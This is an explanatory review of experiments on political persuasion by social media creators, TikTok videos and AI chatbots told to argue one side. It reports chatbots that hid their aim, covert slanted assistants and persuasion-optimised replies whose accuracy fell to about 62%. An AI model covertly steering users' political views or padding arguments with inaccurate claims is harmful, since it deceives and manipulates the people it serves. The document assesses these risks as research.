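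### What the creators changed

All three quiz groups, including the one that followed non-political creators, knew more about politics than the control group. The quizzes led participants to spend about 10% more time on social media overall, which may explain the non-political group's extra knowledge.

Both kinds of progressive creator moved people's policy views to the left, by about 0.1 standard deviations relative to the non-political group just before the election. Followers of progressive creators also became more favourable to Kamala Harris and the Democrats and less favourable to Donald Trump and the Republicans. The mostly political creators had the larger effect on these ratings, and their followers were several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Harris. By January the effects on opinions had weakened.

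The January survey also asked participants to choose causes for a donation. The two progressive groups favoured liberal over conservative causes by about 10 percentage points (0.15 SD) more than the others did. This is the study's most convincing result because it involves a decision about money and appears against both the control group and the non-political group. However, the quizzes had ended only a few weeks earlier, so it provides little evidence about how long the effect lasts.

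None of the creators made people more likely to register, vote, protest or otherwise take part in politics. Turnout in 2024 was the second highest since the 1960s, which left fewer people to mobilise.

An effect of 0.1 SD is close to that of seven weeks of exposure to X's algorithm. Chmel and colleagues argue that it exceeds the usual effect of campaign outreach or partisan media. The study calls for some caution because the team used one-sided tests for the effects it had predicted, which need less evidence to reach significance than the usual two-sided tests, and because two of the five authors worked for the programme that paid some of the creators. Those two authors helped design the experiment but had no access to the data, and the team registered its hypotheses in advance.

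### The group that moved right

People who followed non-political creators became more conservative than the control group, which nobody had predicted. Chmel and colleagues think the cause is the extra time these people spent on social media during a campaign in which right-leaning content was doing especially well. This explanation would fit the audit of TikTok and the experiment on X.

The viewing histories give this explanation little support. In the control group, only about 7% of the YouTube videos people watched were political, and on average the videos leaned neither left nor right. Watching around 13% more of the same mix should not change anyone's views much. The videos people watched on Instagram and TikTok may have leaned further right, but the study has almost no viewing data from those platforms. The result could also be due to chance.

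The size of the main result depends on whether extra time on social media really pushes people to the right. If it does, the non-political group is the appropriate comparison because it isolates the progressive creators' effect. If the rightward shift was due to chance, comparing with that group exaggerates the creators' effect on policy views and party ratings. The donation result holds in both cases.

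### Trust in the messenger

Creators talk straight to the camera, tell stories about their lives and answer comments, which can make followers feel they know them. Psychologists call this one-sided bond a parasocial relationship. Chmel and colleagues propose that it makes political messages more persuasive. In support, they report that participants in the group with mostly apolitical creators rated their creators as more informative and trustworthy than the other groups rated theirs. They also found that persuasion was strongest among people who felt most connected to their creators and trusted them most.

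Participants who followed mostly apolitical creators shifted their policy views about as much as those who followed mostly political creators. If they watched a typical selection, about 13 of their 65 videos were political, compared with about 50 for the other group. Each political video from a mostly apolitical creator therefore apparently had nearly four times the effect.

Trust is a plausible reason, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The researchers randomly assigned creators, not trust, and people may have warmed to a creator because they already found the message agreeable. The first dozen videos on a theme may also have most of the persuasive effect, whoever makes them. The emails and texts, which covered similar themes without a creator, generally had smaller effects, but a list of five bullet points every two weeks also takes much less attention than a video. Creators can also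 lose trust. Chmel and colleagues cite a study by Kim and York, which found that Instagram influencers' loyal followers engaged with them less after the influencers suddenly began posting about the war between Israel and Hamas.

Chmel and colleagues suspect that they underestimated creators' influence, since people who choose a creator themselves, such as a 16-year-old who has watched the same gamer for three years, probably feel a stronger bond than people paid to follow one. But they could also have overestimated it, because the payments made people watch closely and real followers often already agree with a creator, which leaves less room for persuasion.

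The main results pool participants aged 18 to 45 and include no separate estimate for those under 30. If the ages followed a bell curve, about a third of the participants were under 30, and roughly 90 of them remained in each quiz group by January. The margin of error on a comparison with the control group would then be about 0.25 SD before statistical adjustment, so an effect twice as large among young adults as among everyone else could easily go unnoticed. Even so, these participants were much closer to young users in age and choice of platform than the 50-year-olds in the experiment on X.

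### Pro-China videos on a copy of TikTok

Some creators promote a foreign country, whether or not its government pays them. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, searched TikTok in February 2025 and found 204 accounts that regularly portrayed China favorably and were not known state media. About 10% of these accounts' videos had at least 2.5 million views, twice the share for Chinese state media. Incerti and colleagues estimate that TikTok pays the typical account in its creator payment schemes $400 to $800 a month. These standard payments can therefore fund such videos without money from the Chinese government.

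To test the videos' effect, the researchers built a copy of the TikTok app and had more than 8,500 American adults, with an average age of 47, use it for four minutes. Some feeds contained videos from pro-China creators, some contained videos from Chinese state media, and others contained only entertainment or nature videos. Four in five participants could skip any video, as on the real app, and the rest had to watch everything. The table shows how opinions differed from those of people who saw no videos about China.

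| Outcome | Creators, skipping allowed | Creators, no skipping | State media, skipping allowed | State media, no skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourability of China (four-point scale) | +0.21 | +0.17 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| View of China's economy (SD) | +0.23 | +0.27 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| View of its political system (SD) | +0.15 | +0.19 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| View of its culture (SD) | +0.13 | +0.24 | −0.03 | +0.05 |

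The creators' videos raised favourability by 0.21 points, or 7% of the scale's range. That is a large shift for four minutes of viewing, and it came mostly from cheerful videos about electric cars, fast trains and modern skylines. State media videos lowered favourability, although the drop among people who couldn't skip them could be due to chance. Neither the creators' videos nor state media's changed how many people signed a petition condemning the Chinese government over the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

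It is unclear whether the messenger or the message made the difference. The state media videos included attacks on American policy and footage of Chinese soldiers, and carried a label identifying their source. All participants also knew from the consent form that they might see content from the Chinese government, a warning that real TikTok users don't get. Participants took the survey straight after watching the videos, so the shift may have faded within days. Most Americans have also probably thought less about China's economy than about their own political parties, which would make these opinions easier to change.

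Incerti and colleagues predicted that younger viewers would shift more than older ones, but they found little difference by age. This is a better test of age differences than most. If a fifth of the participants were under 30, the study could measure the difference between young and older viewers to within about 0.15 SD. It would probably have detected an effect on views of China's economy that was twice as large among young viewers as among older ones, but not one that was 50% larger.

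Viewers under 30 watched an average of 19% of each pro-China creator's video, compared with 32% among older viewers. This shows that younger viewers moved on sooner, but they may have spent just as long on pro-China content overall, because everyone had four minutes to watch and people who swipe sooner reach more videos. The figures therefore don't establish that young people's views shifted as much as older people's with less exposure.

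### Students and political TikTok

The smallest experiment is the only one that dealt solely with young adults. In 2023, Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave assigned students at the University of Missouri to watch popular TikTok videos every day. One group watched Democratic-leaning creators, another watched Republican-leaning ones, and a control group watched mostly animal videos. According to UTHealth Houston's *New Study Finds Viewing Political TikTok Influencers Can Increase Negative Emotional Affect*, 232 students from various fields took part, and 86% of them already used TikTok at least weekly. Liberals, moderates and conservatives each made up about a third of the participants.

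Chmel and colleagues describe the study as a month long, but this is probably a mistake, since two accounts from people close to the study give a shorter time. Landgrave, interviewed in Colorado Arts and Sciences Magazine's *TikTok doesn’t change minds—it changes moods* (2026), says it lasted a week, and UTHealth Houston, where Alsharawy works, says the procedures spanned five days.

The students who watched political videos reported more sadness, anxiety and anger than the control group, whichever party the videos favoured. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Landgrave had expected a change, because the team had chosen young adults for their unsettled views.

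This experiment rules out a dramatic change in attitudes within a week, but not much else, so the headline "TikTok doesn't change minds" goes too far. With about 77 students in each group, the margin of error on a comparison of attitudes is roughly 0.3 SD. Measuring attitudes beforehand can narrow it, but probably not to anything close to 0.1 SD, the size of the effect that Chmel and colleagues found after months. To have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, the experiment would have needed about 1,600 students per group. The assigned videos were also only an addition to the students' normal viewing.

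The emotional effect is better supported, but its measured size depends on what the control group watched. Animal videos may have cheered that group up, which would make the political videos look more depressing than they are. It is also unclear how long the mood lasts. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, similar effects on mood had disappeared by the final survey. Landgrave speculates that years of such videos could radicalise people, but says the study can't show this.

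### Videos that make no argument

Many political videos on TikTok make no checkable claim. An "edit" is a short montage of clips of a famous person, set to dramatic music. In *Thirst Traps and Quick Cuts*, Munger and Li tested how edits of politicians affect the politicians' ratings. They ran the experiment online in June 2024 with 2,303 American adults who matched the national population in age, gender and race (Dolan, 2025, *TikTok “edits” can reshape how voters see politicians, study suggests*).

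Some participants watched three edits of celebrities, and the others watched one edit each of Trump, Joe Biden and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The Trump and Biden edits came in two styles, one that made the politician look attractive and one that made him look powerful. Trump's favourability rose by 2.2 points out of 100 after the attractive edit and by 3.1 after the powerful one. Biden's favourability did not change significantly after either style.

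Looks alone can't explain the difference. The attractive edit of Biden raised ratings of his appearance by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, nearly twice as much as either edit did for Trump, but it didn't make people like him more. Munger and Li suspect that the Trump edits were better made. They had picked popular examples of each type from TikTok, so the edits differed in quality as well as in other ways.

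The effects did not vary much with age, party or TikTok use, which agrees with the earlier evidence that single messages shift the views of young and old people by similar amounts. Participants gave their ratings immediately after watching, so the 3-point change may not have lasted. But seeing an edit of the same politician every few days could renew the effect, and fact-checking can't counter a video that makes no factual claims.

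### From a suggested account to a changed opinion

If the accounts people follow can change their opinions, a system that suggests accounts might do so too. A person would have to accept the suggestion, watch what the creator posts, and be persuaded by it. In the experiment on X, switching on the algorithm led people to follow more conservative accounts. Chmel and colleagues showed that following and watching creators can change opinions, but they paid people to do it. In the other three experiments, researchers just showed people videos. None of these experiments measured all three steps.

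Chmel and colleagues gave some participants only recommendations, using a neural network to match each person with creators they would probably enjoy, much as a platform does. These recommendations raised reported viewing about 30% as much as the quizzes did, and knowledge of the creators' videos about 15% as much. If persuasion shrinks in proportion, recommendations alone would have moved policy views by roughly 0.015 to 0.03 SD. Reliably detecting even the larger effect would take about 17,000 people per group.

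A platform's own suggestions could be more effective than a list at the end of a survey, because they appear while people are already scrolling and the platform can repeat them every day. However, following progressive creators did not make the other videos that participants watched on YouTube more political or more liberal, probably because about 65 new videos were too few to change what the algorithm had learned from about a thousand others.

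An audit that searched feeds for political accounts would probably miss the mostly apolitical creators. Their followers' policy views moved, although the followers noticed no significant change in the political lean of what they watched. A recommender system with no information about a 19-year-old's politics could suggest a cook to her purely because she likes cooking videos, and she could then hear the cook's views on health care along with the recipes.

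## Experiments with chatbots told to persuade

A chatbot can answer a person's objections as they come up, whereas a creator makes the same case to every follower. To test how far such a conversation can move opinions, researchers tell a model to argue for one side and measure people's views before and after. Participants in the experiments below were adults, mostly recruited through websites that pay people to take part in studies, and the main results combine adults of all ages.

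### The standard design

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for rent control. They ask people how far they agree with a few statements about it and average the answers into a score from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to one of two groups. The treatment group chats for about ten minutes with a model that has hidden instructions to argue for rent control. The control group has no conversation, or one about a neutral subject such as recycling. Afterward, everyone answers the same questions again.

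The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' final averages, which excludes any change that comes from answering the questions twice. It is an average movement along the scale, so an effect of 10 points doesn't mean 10% of people changed sides.

The first rating makes the result more precise. Suppose answers have a spread of 25 points, and first and second ratings correlate at 0.8. Adjusting for the first rating reduces the spread to 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error falls from 2.2 points to 1.3. Without the first rating, the same precision would require almost three times as many people.

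### Nineteen models and 707 issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 British adults gave 76,977 responses in three experiments. Nineteen models argued for positions on 707 political issues, balanced between left and right. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points, nearly twice the effect Coppock gives for a typical persuasive article.

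The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive. The table shows the average gain from each change, in points.

| Change | Effect before | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
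| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Choosing the most persuasive reply is a form of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. It was trained to predict that movement from the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to shift the person's opinion most. Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference to how persuasive it was.

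Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. The gain was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model whose effect rose from 5.7 to 8.6 points. It then matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. Anyone can download an open model of this size and run it on modest hardware, so companies' rules for their own chatbots would not stop a determined campaign.

Ordinary commercial post-training can matter just as much. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, slightly more than the gain Hackenburg and colleagues predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the two versions.

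The instructions raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. The researchers compared a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. An instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, did worse than the basic instruction, although it has worked for human canvassers.

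Giving the model personal information made it little more persuasive, even when that included a person's age, gender, politics and reasons for their opinion. No form of personalisation added more than 1 point. However, even the "impersonal" versions, which had no such profile, could still tailor their replies to what the user wrote.

The conversations' advantage over written messages mostly faded within a month. Right after a conversation with GPT-4o, opinion had moved by 8.8 points, compared with 6.1 points after a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, the effects had shrunk to 3.2 and 3.0 points, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a remaining advantage of a point or so.

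### Candidates in three elections

People may have weaker opinions on most of those 707 issues than on a presidential candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the United States, more than 2,000 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for one of them, and then rated their preference again.

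Trump supporters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved 2.3 points towards Trump. Polskie Radio reports that these shifts are about four times as large as those video adverts produced in earlier experiments. Shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. The table gives two measures of the change in a candidate's support, in percentage points.

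| Candidate the chatbot supported | Compared with people whose chatbot supported the rival | Compared with the same people before the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Trump | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 | 7.2 |

The first comparison combines two pushes in opposite directions, so it overstates the effect of one chatbot compared with no conversation. The second is closer to that effect, although it has no control group. In Poland, the first comparison gave 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki.

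The American effects may be smaller because most voters had already heard a great deal about both candidates. In support of this, Scientific American reports that the largest shift came from a group of 500 Massachusetts residents discussing a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject on which many people had probably heard few arguments.

A referee notes in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that about a third of the effect in the American experiment remained more than a month later. That third is roughly 1 point.

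### Debaters, canvassers and campaign adverts

If skilled humans could persuade people as well as chatbots do, chatbots would mainly make persuasion cheaper. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared recent models with several kinds of human persuader. Participants typed messages about British policies to a partner without being told whether it was a person or a model.

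The human persuaders included canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table compares each group's effect with the models', in points.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
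|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 debaters practised against the AI, saw how far they had moved the other person in each earlier conversation, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The figure for the AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate analysis, in which its lead before coaching was 6.0 points. Coaching reduced the lead, although the improvement in the debaters' own effect could be due to chance.

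Speed and length appear to explain most of the gap between the models and the debaters. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write replies of 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that AI's advantage comes from how much it can write and might shrink or disappear in spoken conversation.

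The humans were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A 17-year-old may give more weight to a friend or a teacher than to a debating champion who sends anonymous messages. The experiment can't show whether AI would be more persuasive than people the listener already trusts.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign adverts. They tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI across two experiments with 19,145 people. They used four of the models and a video advert of 30 to 60 seconds to argue that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points on average, and the advert raised it by 13.5.

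That was the only direct comparison with an advert. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the video screen blank, so Chen and colleagues estimated the advert's effect from an earlier experiment, adjusting for differences between the samples. By this estimate, the advert moved 5.9% of people, while the chatbots moved 13.6%. The second experiment tested newer models but no advert. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest overall effect, at 18.7 percentage points, and Grok 4 had the smallest, at 11.8.

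These figures look larger than those in the British studies partly because they count people who switched to supporting a policy, while the British studies measure average movement along a scale. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 on that scale adds 2 points to the total, but could count as having switched in a yes-or-no measure.

The chatbots also had more time than the adverts, since a typical conversation lasted seven turns and included more than 600 words from the model. A video may be just as persuasive per minute. The comparison is still useful to a campaign choosing between the two formats, provided it can get people to stay for the conversation.

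In the first experiment, the models argued the assigned side every time. In the second, the researchers recorded one refusal, in which Claude discussed both sides instead. The companies' safeguards at the time therefore did almost nothing to prevent one-sided political persuasion on these subjects.

### Why many factual claims persuade

In the study of 707 issues, models were more persuasive when they made more claims that a fact-checker could verify. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. When told to use evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

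The comparison with expert humans gave a similar result. Unrestricted models made about 37 claims per conversation, while models held to human speed and length made about 12. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between 13 groups of conversations. That figure describes group averages, so it does not mean that the number of claims would predict how much a particular person's views will change.

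Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues give three possible explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little persuasion, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Under the second explanation, if each claim had a 5% chance of being the one that persuades a particular person, 10 claims would give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and 25 claims would give 72%. Each extra claim adds less because many people have already heard the argument that persuades them. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

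The election experiments tested the role of facts in persuasion by instructing models to argue without them. In Canada, a model that argued for Poilievre raised the share intending to vote for him by 7.2 points under its normal instructions, but by only 2.5 points when told to avoid facts and evidence. Chen and colleagues object that banning facts may make a model worse at conversation in general, which would itself make it less persuasive.

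Their own results complicate the explanation further. They told their models to use information, the instruction that had worked best in the British study, and found no overall gain. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose effect was 20.3 points with the instruction and 17.4 without. But it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. The instruction may add little because newer models already use plenty of evidence without it, but this can't explain why GPT-5 did so much worse.

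Chen and colleagues also rated the style of 4,790 conversations. Opinions moved further when the chatbot suggested concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, and less far when it argued against the person directly. Citing sources and numbers was not linked to how far opinions moved. These are only correlations, and a model may be more likely to suggest action to someone who already seems persuaded. Dense factual argument is a well-supported explanation for why the models in the British studies were persuasive, but it does not hold for every model.

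### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

A long list of claims persuades people even if some of them are false. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used an AI system with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the share was lower for the most persuasive models and instructions. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims rated accurate dropped from 78% to 62%.

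A plausible reason is that a model asked for more and more evidence runs out of well-established facts that support its side, then uses weaker or invented ones. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive.

In the comparison with expert humans, the share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no relationship with whether people thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. An adult may therefore feel better informed after a chat but be less well informed than before, and these results include no evidence that a teenager would be better at noticing falsehoods.

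To estimate how persuasive a chatbot could become, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. Those conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who started out opposed. About 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate.

In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) warn that such imbalances can spread even when models are told to be truthful (reported in Nature Asia, 2025).

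### Arguing for conspiracy theories

False conspiracy theories have fewer true arguments in their favor than most political positions do. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a model less persuasive when it argues for one. They instructed GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory with American adults who were unsure about it. The model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version, with OpenAI's safeguards, had much the same effect as a version without them.

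A second conversation, in which the model corrected the false claims, reversed the increase in belief. Telling the model from the start to use only accurate information also made it much less able to promote the theories. This second result is encouraging because adding such an instruction costs a company almost nothing.

The instruction would probably do less about a political slant. A model arguing for rent control could follow it perfectly while listing only the true points in favour and omitting those against. The instruction also depends on the operator wanting accuracy, and a correction reaches only the people who have the second conversation.

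### From opinions to petitions and donations

Someone may agree with a chatbot without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether 14,779 British adults would sign real petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform and child poverty, after talking to a model instructed to hide its aim. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website and completed every step.

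Talking to a persuasive chatbot raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral subject. People in the first experiment also gave an average of 8 pence more of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition. In Chmel and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, following creators for months did not make people more politically active. One likely reason for the difference is that the chatbots asked for one easy action that people could take on the spot.

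The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, even in the first experiment the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The results therefore don't establish that the two effects are unrelated, but they do show that ranking chatbots by how much they change opinions is a poor way to predict which will get people to act.

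A second finding supports this. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. The best strategy for signatures, at 23.7 points, let the model combine all the others, which included stirring emotion and helping people plan when and how they would act.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but gained signatures mostly from people who already had. A study that measured only opinions would miss a 19-year-old who has always cared about child poverty but signs a petition for the first time because of a chatbot.

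The same was true of money in the comparison with canvassers. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. But when the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither group's earlier conversation had a detectable effect. Signing a petition and giving away part of a bonus are much easier than voting or changing a habit.

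### Would it work outside a paid experiment?

Perhaps the most serious objection is that participants were paid for their attention. A referee of Lin and colleagues' study pointed out that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, and that voters in a real campaign are more distracted and more cynical. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. This may have made some of them more guarded, so it isn't obvious whether the same chatbot would be more or less persuasive without the warning.

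In reply, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues point out that their participants could leave after two turns without losing any pay, yet stayed for an average of seven. This shows that people found the conversations interesting enough to continue, but not that they would have started one without being paid, which the researchers themselves call a critical bottleneck.

People also rarely look for a chatbot that disagrees with them. But a campaign can contact voters first, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. An ordinary chatbot could also argue for one side while answering a question about something else. An eight-week covert trial, described in the next section, tested this.

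Until recently, the lack of long follow-ups was another fair criticism. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and that remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. AI's lasting effect suggests that people hadn't merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would keep that up for months.

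The effect on the average voter depends as much on how many people have such a conversation as on how persuasive it is. If one voter in 20 had one, an effect of 12.9 points among them would move the average voter by about 0.6 points that day. If the effect among them was 1.9 points the following year, the average shift would be about 0.1 points. Repeated conversations could sustain or increase the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

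### What the experiments show about age

Because the participants were adults, these results provide no direct evidence about minors. They also provide little evidence about young adults. The supplement to the study of 707 issues has no section on effects by age, even though the study's sample is far larger than in any of the feed experiments.

In that supplement, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reweighted their participants to match the British population in age, sex and education, and the results hardly changed. If 20-year-olds had changed their views several times as much as 60-year-olds, reweighting should have changed the average, unless the sample already had nearly the same mix of ages as the population. This makes a very large difference by age less likely, but the check could easily have missed a moderate one.

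The comparison with expert humans tested whether 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics affected AI's lead over human persuaders. Only people's starting opinion and their knowledge of the issue clearly did. The lead was 7.0 points among less informed people and 5.4 among better informed ones. A 15-year-old who has read little about housing policy may resemble the less informed adults in this respect. But the test measured only the gap between AI and human persuaders, so it would not detect a group that moved 3 points further whether the persuader was AI or human.

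The more important question for young people is how long the effect lasts. If they have fewer settled views to return to, as Keskintürk's explanation suggests, young and older people could change their views equally during a conversation and differ only months later. The follow-up in September 2026 was too small to detect such a difference. If a fifth of those questioned were under 30, the margin of error on the difference between them and older people would be about 3.6 points, nearly twice the remaining effect. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take a follow-up of around 37,000 people, or a study that recruited mainly young adults from the start.

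## Experiments with hidden slant and repeated exposure

A 19-year-old who asks a chatbot for help with her monthly budget may hardly notice that it has taken a side if it mentions in passing that rent caps tend to reduce the supply of flats. She would expect arguments if she had agreed to debate rent control. Hidden slant is more like a feed than a debate, because each exposure is small and any effect has to build up over weeks. Researchers have tested hidden slants in chatbots, writing assistants and AI advisers, but none of the experiments below includes results for minors.

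### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The closest test of ordinary use is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their earlier view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did the same, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

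Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about 11 times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

People in the third group did change their views on this policy, so resistance to persuasion alone doesn't explain why the covert chatbot had such a small effect. Their shift of 0.36 SD is 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, assuming the usual standard deviation of 25 points. That is about the same as the average effect of openly persuasive chatbots across 707 British issues.

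Such trials are rare, partly because they require researchers to deceive people in their daily lives. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the tactics of AI agents in a covert Reddit experiment that ended early after an ethical backlash.

### What the small effect rules out

If the three groups were equally large and nobody dropped out, each had about 1,050 people. The margin of error on a comparison between two groups would be about 0.085 SD, or 0.05 SD after adjusting for people's earlier views. With that adjustment, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to about 0.085 SD. That rules out an effect close to that of an open conversation, and probably also one as large as the 0.12 SD shift among people who switched on X's algorithm. On the yes-or-no question, the margin would be 3 or 4 points, so the true effect could be zero or several times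 the reported 1 point.

The average of 0.034 SD could also hide a strong effect on a few people. If one user in ten discussed the policy at length and moved by 0.36 SD, as in an open debate, while the rest never raised it, covert argument would be powerful but rarely occur. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use an older political science theory in which a person must first receive a message and then accept it. An open conversation ensures that the user receives the message, but a covert chatbot can deliver it only if the user brings up the subject.

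This limits how far the result extends to other topics. Few people ask a chatbot about economic policy every day, but a teenager worried about his body may well ask about diet and exercise that often. He would encounter a slant on those subjects many more times in eight weeks.

The result also doesn't show what happens after eight weeks. If the effect grew at the same rate and never faded, it would reach 0.22 SD after a year. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that only about 40% of the effect of an open conversation remained a month later. If covert effects fade as quickly, each month's new influence would soon roughly equal what had faded, and the total would level off at about 0.04 SD. The total for young people might be closer to 0.22 SD if their opinions drift back less.

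Even a small effect could matter if one company's chatbot had the same slant for millions of users. Suppose a city of a million voters is about to approve rent control by 503,000 votes to 497,000, and 400,000 of the voters use a chatbot that quietly argues against it. The chatbot in the trial opposed whatever each person believed, but one that always takes the same side can convert only the people who disagree with it, here about 200,000 supporters of rent control. If 1% of them switch, the measure still passes, by 501,000 to 499,000. If the true effect is 4 points, 8,000 switch and it fails. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than 1 percentage point.

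In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in real politics. The trial suggests this is because people seldom have the kind of conversation that produces such effects. However, the lack of visible effects does little to rule out small ones, because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, too large to detect a 1-point shift.

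### Secrecy made less difference than the amount of argument

The covert chatbot hid its aim, but it also had far fewer chances to argue than the open one. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only the openness. An AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed, and the researchers told some of them beforehand that it would try to persuade them. Belief fell by 9.1 points in this group, an estimated 1.8 points less than without the announcement. The difference could be due to chance, and the plausible range runs from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more.

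Hiding the aim therefore gives a persuader at most a moderate advantage. The gap in the eight-week trial must come mainly from how much argument people received. In *Just the Facts*, the AI normally wrote about 1,200 words and made 26 factual claims per conversation. Halving the length did not detectably weaken the effect, but removing the facts did, and belief then fell by only 3.8 points. A chatbot that slips a sentence or two into an answer about something else can include perhaps one fact.

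Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This is the best-supported reading of the evidence for political arguments in everyday chats, but it is less reassuring when users ask the AI to help them form an opinion or make a choice.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

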